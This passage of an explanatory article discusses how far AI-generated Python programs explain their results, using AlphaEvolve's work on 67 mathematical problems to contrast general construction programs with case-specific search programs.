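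None of these projects measured whether other people understood the programs better than they would have understood a network. The programs are also written in Python, which restricts very little, so nothing in the language keeps them short. A language model can supply names and comments, but these may be misleading.

How much a program explains also depends on what it is for. In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In one mode, it looks for a program that constructs a solution for every size of a problem, and mathematicians can study that program for a general pattern. In the other, it writes programs that search for a good solution to one particular case. These search programs can give better results, but a person who reads one learns how the computer looked for the solution and may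 still not know why the solution is good.
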